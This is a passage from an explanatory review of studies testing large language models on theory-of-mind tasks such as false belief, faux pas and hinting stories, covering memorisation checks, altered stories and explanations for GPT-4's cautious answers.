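In one of the sarcasm stories, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a bag of flour falls and bursts everywhere. His father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but answered that the father had not yet noticed the mess. De Haan and colleagues think this answer makes some sense for a system that cannot picture the kitchen.

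The study used only a few stories of each kind and tested no people, so it shows that these models make few mistakes but not how they compare with human participants. The same models still failed some altered false belief stories.

In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues (2026) gave an adapted strange stories test to people and five models, varying how many useful clues and distracting details each story contained. Earlier and smaller models did worse with fewer clues and, to some extent, with distracting details. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, performed about as well as people even in the hardest versions.

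Faux pas scores are harder to update. Holl-Etten and colleagues published their results in 2026 but collected the data in November 2023, so their study covers the same generation of models as the 2024 study. They gave GPT-4 the adult version of the test ten times and found near-human accuracy, well above the earlier study's figure of about 60%.

The difference is probably partly due to the method. Holl-Etten and colleagues worded their prompts to discourage vague answers, because the models had often offered several possibilities in pilot tests. They also scored six questions per story, including why the remark was awkward and how the other person felt, rather than only whether the speaker knew. GPT-4 still used words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its answers across the study's three tests.

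Newer models' high scores on the CogToM collection don't fill this gap, because its questions are multiple-choice and don't allow the noncommittal answers that accounted for most of the marks GPT-4 lost on the faux pas test.

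## New and altered stories as checks on memorised answers

Most of the tests appear in journals and online databases, so the models may have learned the answers from their training text. Strachan and colleagues checked for this with their 18 new stories. A model that had only memorised the published stories should do clearly worse on the new ones. The researchers also tested people on the new stories, because a drop in a model's score could also mean that those stories were harder.

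The table compares scores on new stories with scores on published ones. Where a difference was not significant, it gives the Bayes factor (BF).

| Test | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Near perfect on both | Near perfect on both | Near perfect on both | Near perfect on both |
| Hinting | Better on new | No difference (BF 0.91) | No difference (BF 0.61) | Better on new |
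| Strange stories | No difference (BF 0.22) | No difference (too little variation for a BF) | No difference (BF 1.46) | No difference (BF 0.46) |
| Faux pas | Better on new | No difference (BF 0.77) | Worse on new | No difference (BF 0.43) |

Only GPT-3.5's faux pas score was lower on the new stories than on the published ones. It had already failed almost all the published faux pas stories, so memorised answers can't have been helping it much. LLaMA2 did better on the new hints than on the published ones, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. People also found the new hints easier.

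These results are weaker evidence against memorisation than they seem. A Bayes factor below about a third favours "no difference", and only the human result for strange stories is that low. All six values for the models are inconclusive, so the data show no drop for GPT-4 or LLaMA2 but can't rule one out.

Easier stories could also hide a drop in a model's score, because simpler hints might make up for marks it lost on unfamiliar ones. The team compared scores on new and published stories separately for people and for each model, but did not test whether a model's change in score differed from the human change. The new stories also came last in every session, so any improvement during a session, like GPT-3.5's on irony, would have raised scores on them.

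Strachan and colleagues regard the check as convincing for hinting and strange stories, where a model has to write an explanation that fits the particular story. They concede that it is "of limited strength" for false belief and faux pas, because the stories within each test share a structure that a model could learn and apply to new ones. Researchers call this a Clever Hans shortcut, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of people who knew the answer.

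### Altered false belief stories

The sceptical referee had the same worry about the new false belief stories. In the review file published by Nature Human Behaviour, the referee reduced them to a formula in which X puts something in one place and leaves, Y moves it, and X comes back. Renaming the characters in a famous story would not make a new test, and the referee thought these stories were still too close to the original.

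A fair test needed a story that the machine had not already memorised, like a new sum in the referee's multiplication example. The referee offered one in which Anna leaves her purse with Beth, who thinks about taking out their concert tickets but moves them to another pocket only after Anna has come back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the pocket where she had first put them.

The authors agreed that such stress tests were crucial. For the revised paper they took four changes from Ullman and applied each to three stories. In the story where Mia moves Lucy's orange juice from the cupboard to the fridge, the changes were:

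- **Transparent:** The two hiding places are a clear plastic box and a glass-fronted cabinet.
- **Preposition:** Lucy puts the juice *on* the cupboard and Mia moves it *on* to the fridge. Lucy looks around the kitchen when she gets back.
- **Testimony:** Mia texts Lucy that she is going to move the juice to the fridge, and Lucy believes her.
- **Mover:** The question is where Mia will look.

In all four versions, the expected answer is where the juice is now. Including the standard versions, there were 15 stories. Each model answered each story 15 times, in a new chat each time, and about 50 people answered each story.

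Strachan and colleagues report in their supplement that both GPT models failed the transparent, preposition and testimony versions. LLaMA2 did about as badly but consistently passed the mover version. People did well on the testimony and mover versions. On the transparent and preposition versions, they tended to answer that Lucy would look where she had left the juice.

The authors concluded that the models' failures were hard to interpret, because a model might be following the familiar script or failing to account for the fact that people can see through glass. They noticed that people failed only the versions in which Lucy can't learn about the move until she is back in the kitchen.

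The referee was not persuaded. Ordinary false belief stories also require some physics, since the reader has to know that someone outside a room can't see what happens in it. When the referee asked whether people and models fail for the same reasons, Strachan and colleagues pointed to their faux pas follow-ups, but those experiments don't explain the false belief results.

The testimony version is the best evidence for the referee's side, because it doesn't depend on what Lucy can see, and people passed it while the models failed. But after Lucy has read Mia's text, the story still says that she "doesn't know what happened in the kitchen when she was away". A reader who takes that sentence literally will expect her to look in the cupboard. People coped with the contradiction, but it may have misled the models.

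### Kosinski's matched controls

Kosinski dealt with shortcuts by making the scoring stricter. In one task from *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. In three control stories, Sam has no reason to be wrong because she looks in the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, making eight in total.

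For each story, the model had to complete one sentence about what was in the bag and another about what Sam believed. It got credit for the task only if it completed all 16 correctly. A model that assumes the character is always wrong will fail the controls, and a model that always answers "chocolate" will fail the swapped stories.

Adding the controls cut the share of tasks solved by a November 2022 version of GPT-3 from 60% to 20%. GPT-4's score fell less, from 95% to 75%, after Kosinski both revised the stories and added the controls. In the 2024 battery, by contrast, each false belief answer earned its own point, so a model could score well without getting matched versions of the same story right.

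Kosinski also thought Ullman had too little evidence. Ullman had altered two of the 40 tasks, and a handful of failures doesn't show how often a model would fail. Strachan's team had somewhat more evidence, with three stories for each change.

GPT-4 passed Kosinski's testimony control in a story about a cat. In that version, Mark moves the cat, then phones John and tells him where it is. In the version by Strachan and colleagues, Mark only announces the move in advance, and the story then states that John doesn't know what happened. The two studies also differed in format and in when they tested GPT-4, but the contrast suggests that wording could account for some of GPT-4's failures.

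### Altered stories in 2026

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, tested six open models on ten kinds of alteration, five of them from Ullman. On average, the models answered 67% of standard questions correctly, 39% with transparent containers and 33% with changed prepositions. Accuracy did not fall when the question was about another character (72%). Llama 3, the best of the six, fell from 100% on standard stories to 43% with transparent containers and 20% with changed prepositions.

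Asking the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy on some alterations and lowered it on others. When a known trickster gave the character false information, average accuracy rose from 36% to 61%. When the character had to guess what was in a gift box from clues about what the giver thought she liked, it fell from 38% to 26%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and each model's score on one kind of alteration is based on at most 14 questions. Nickel and colleagues didn't collect answers from people, so their results can't show which alterations people would find easy.

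De Haan and colleagues gave newer models freshly written stories, in case Ullman's own had entered the training data. GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini handled most of the changes well, but all four scored zero on the preposition stories, and only GPT-5 scored above zero on the transparent ones. Claude made more mistakes with its reasoning switched off. In one story, Jake fills a box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude first answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

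The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the theory of mind performance of leading models as brittle under simple changes. This is fair, but the two changes that de Haan's models failed on are the same two that people failed on in the 2024 study.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that a reader has to picture the scene to see why these changes matter. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. Neither suggestion explains why people, who have seen plenty of transparent containers, give the same wrong answer. The familiar plot may mislead both people and models. Claude's reasoning on one preposition story fits that idea. Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and then gave the answer to the classic version.

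### Three explanations for GPT-4's faux pas score

In the faux pas test, the GPT models usually saw that the remark was hurtful but would not say whether the speaker knew why. Of their 349 wrong answers to that question, only two stated that the speaker did know. Nearly all the others called it unclear. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations:

- **Failure of inference:** The model can't work out what the speaker knew. Doing so takes social knowledge that is not in the story, such as the fact that it is rude to insult a friend's new curtains.
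- **Buridan's ass:** The model thinks of the right explanation but can't choose between it and others. The name comes from a donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay.
- **Hyperconservatism:** The model finds the right explanation and rates it as the likeliest, but is too cautious to commit to it.

Strachan, Becchio and colleagues reworded the last question to distinguish between three possible reasons for the model's failure. They had first asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and now asked whether it was more likely that she knew or didn't know. If the model couldn't make the inference, it should still fail to give the right explanation. If it couldn't choose between explanations, it should offer several as equally plausible. If it was only being cautious, it should now answer that Lisa probably didn't know.

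GPT-4 answered every story correctly on this faux pas likelihood test. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, but it needed a follow-up question on about 3% of stories and did not identify the faux pas on about 9%. Strachan and colleagues took this as support for hyperconservatism. Holl-Etten and colleagues obtained near-human faux pas scores with prompts that discouraged vague answers, which fits the same explanation.

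GPT-4's explanations were less impressive than its answers. The models often explained their answers without being asked, and the most common kind of explanation was circular. For example, one explanation was that Lisa probably didn't know the curtains were new because she made the comment without realising that Jill had just bought them. The models rarely gave a full explanation, such as that Alice would have been more careful if she had realised that Emma hadn't heard the competition results.

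A correct answer with a circular reason is weak evidence that the model worked out what the speaker knew. People might also give circular reasons, but no human participants took this version of the test, so there is no human rate for comparison.

Another weakness of the test was that the right answer was always "didn't know". The sceptical referee had asked GPT-4 similar questions without any story, allowing only yes or no, and it nearly always answered yes. Strachan and colleagues replied that a habit of answering yes couldn't explain their results, because their question offered a choice between "knew" and "didn't know". (A figure in the first manuscript had cut the question short.) But they accepted that a model that always attributed ignorance would get full marks. This might also explain LLaMA2's near-perfect score on the original test.

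### The school reunion

The researchers therefore wrote the belief likelihood test, in which the right answer changes with the story's ending. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who spent his time at school alone, writing poetry, but has since become confident. At a ten-year reunion he has a drink with Amanda, who was in his English class. The story has three possible endings:

- **Faux pas:** Amanda tells Michael about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he hasn't come.
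- **Neutral:** She asks, "Do you know where the bar is?"
- **Knowledge implied:** She asks, "Do you still write poetry?"

The question is whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was the boy from her class. A model that always attributes ignorance will give the same answer to all three versions, while one that uses the story should answer "didn't know" more often after the faux pas, and "knew" more often after the question about poetry, than after the neutral remark.

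There were six such stories, each with three endings. The researchers gave each of the 18 versions to about 50 people, 900 in all, and tested each model on every version 15 times, each time in a separate chat.

People and both GPT models shifted their answers in the expected direction in both comparisons. GPT-4 gave unsure answers to the neutral versions 42 times out of 90, which seems reasonable when the remark gives no clue either way. People did so only 28 times out of 303. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 never gave an unsure answer.

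LLaMA2 gave the answer "didn't know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, but its answers did not differ reliably between the neutral and knowledge-implied versions. In their abstract, Strachan, Becchio and colleagues call LLaMA2's superiority on the faux pas test "illusory". That word is a little strong, since LLaMA2 did respond to one of the two changes and the Bayes factor for the other was 0.56, which is inconclusive.

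Answers to the first question, whether anyone had said something they shouldn't have, are clearer evidence of bias. The table gives the percentage of these answers that were "yes".

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA2 found an inappropriate remark every time, even in a story where Amanda only asked where the bar was. GPT-4's answers were close to those of people, so it was not just answering yes to everything.

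### Why GPT-4 was cautious

The referee also objected that a model too cautious to go beyond the text should fail the hinting task. Nobody in a hinting story states what the speaker wants, yet GPT-4 scored almost perfectly. Strachan and colleagues replied that the hinting task invites speculation, which suits a model that generates text, while the faux pas question requires the model to commit to a conclusion.

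This is plausible, but the irony test counts against it. That test also uses a yes-or-no question about what a speaker believes, and GPT-4 committed to the right answer more often than people did. The ironic remarks may have left less doubt than the faux pas stories. The study did not test this possibility or compare open and yes-or-no questions about the same hint.

Strachan, Becchio and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was cautious because it had been trained to avoid unsupported statements. They cite evidence that GPT models had become more reluctant over time to answer opinion questions. The study did not test this explanation, which would require comparing two versions of the same model, one with this training and one without.

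They also suggest that the lack of a body may matter. People have to act, so they find social uncertainty unpleasant and try to settle on the most likely explanation. A chatbot doesn't have to decide whether to approach someone or run away, so it may gain little from making up its mind. No experiment in the study varied this, and LLaMA2, which also has no body, chose a side every time in the belief likelihood test.
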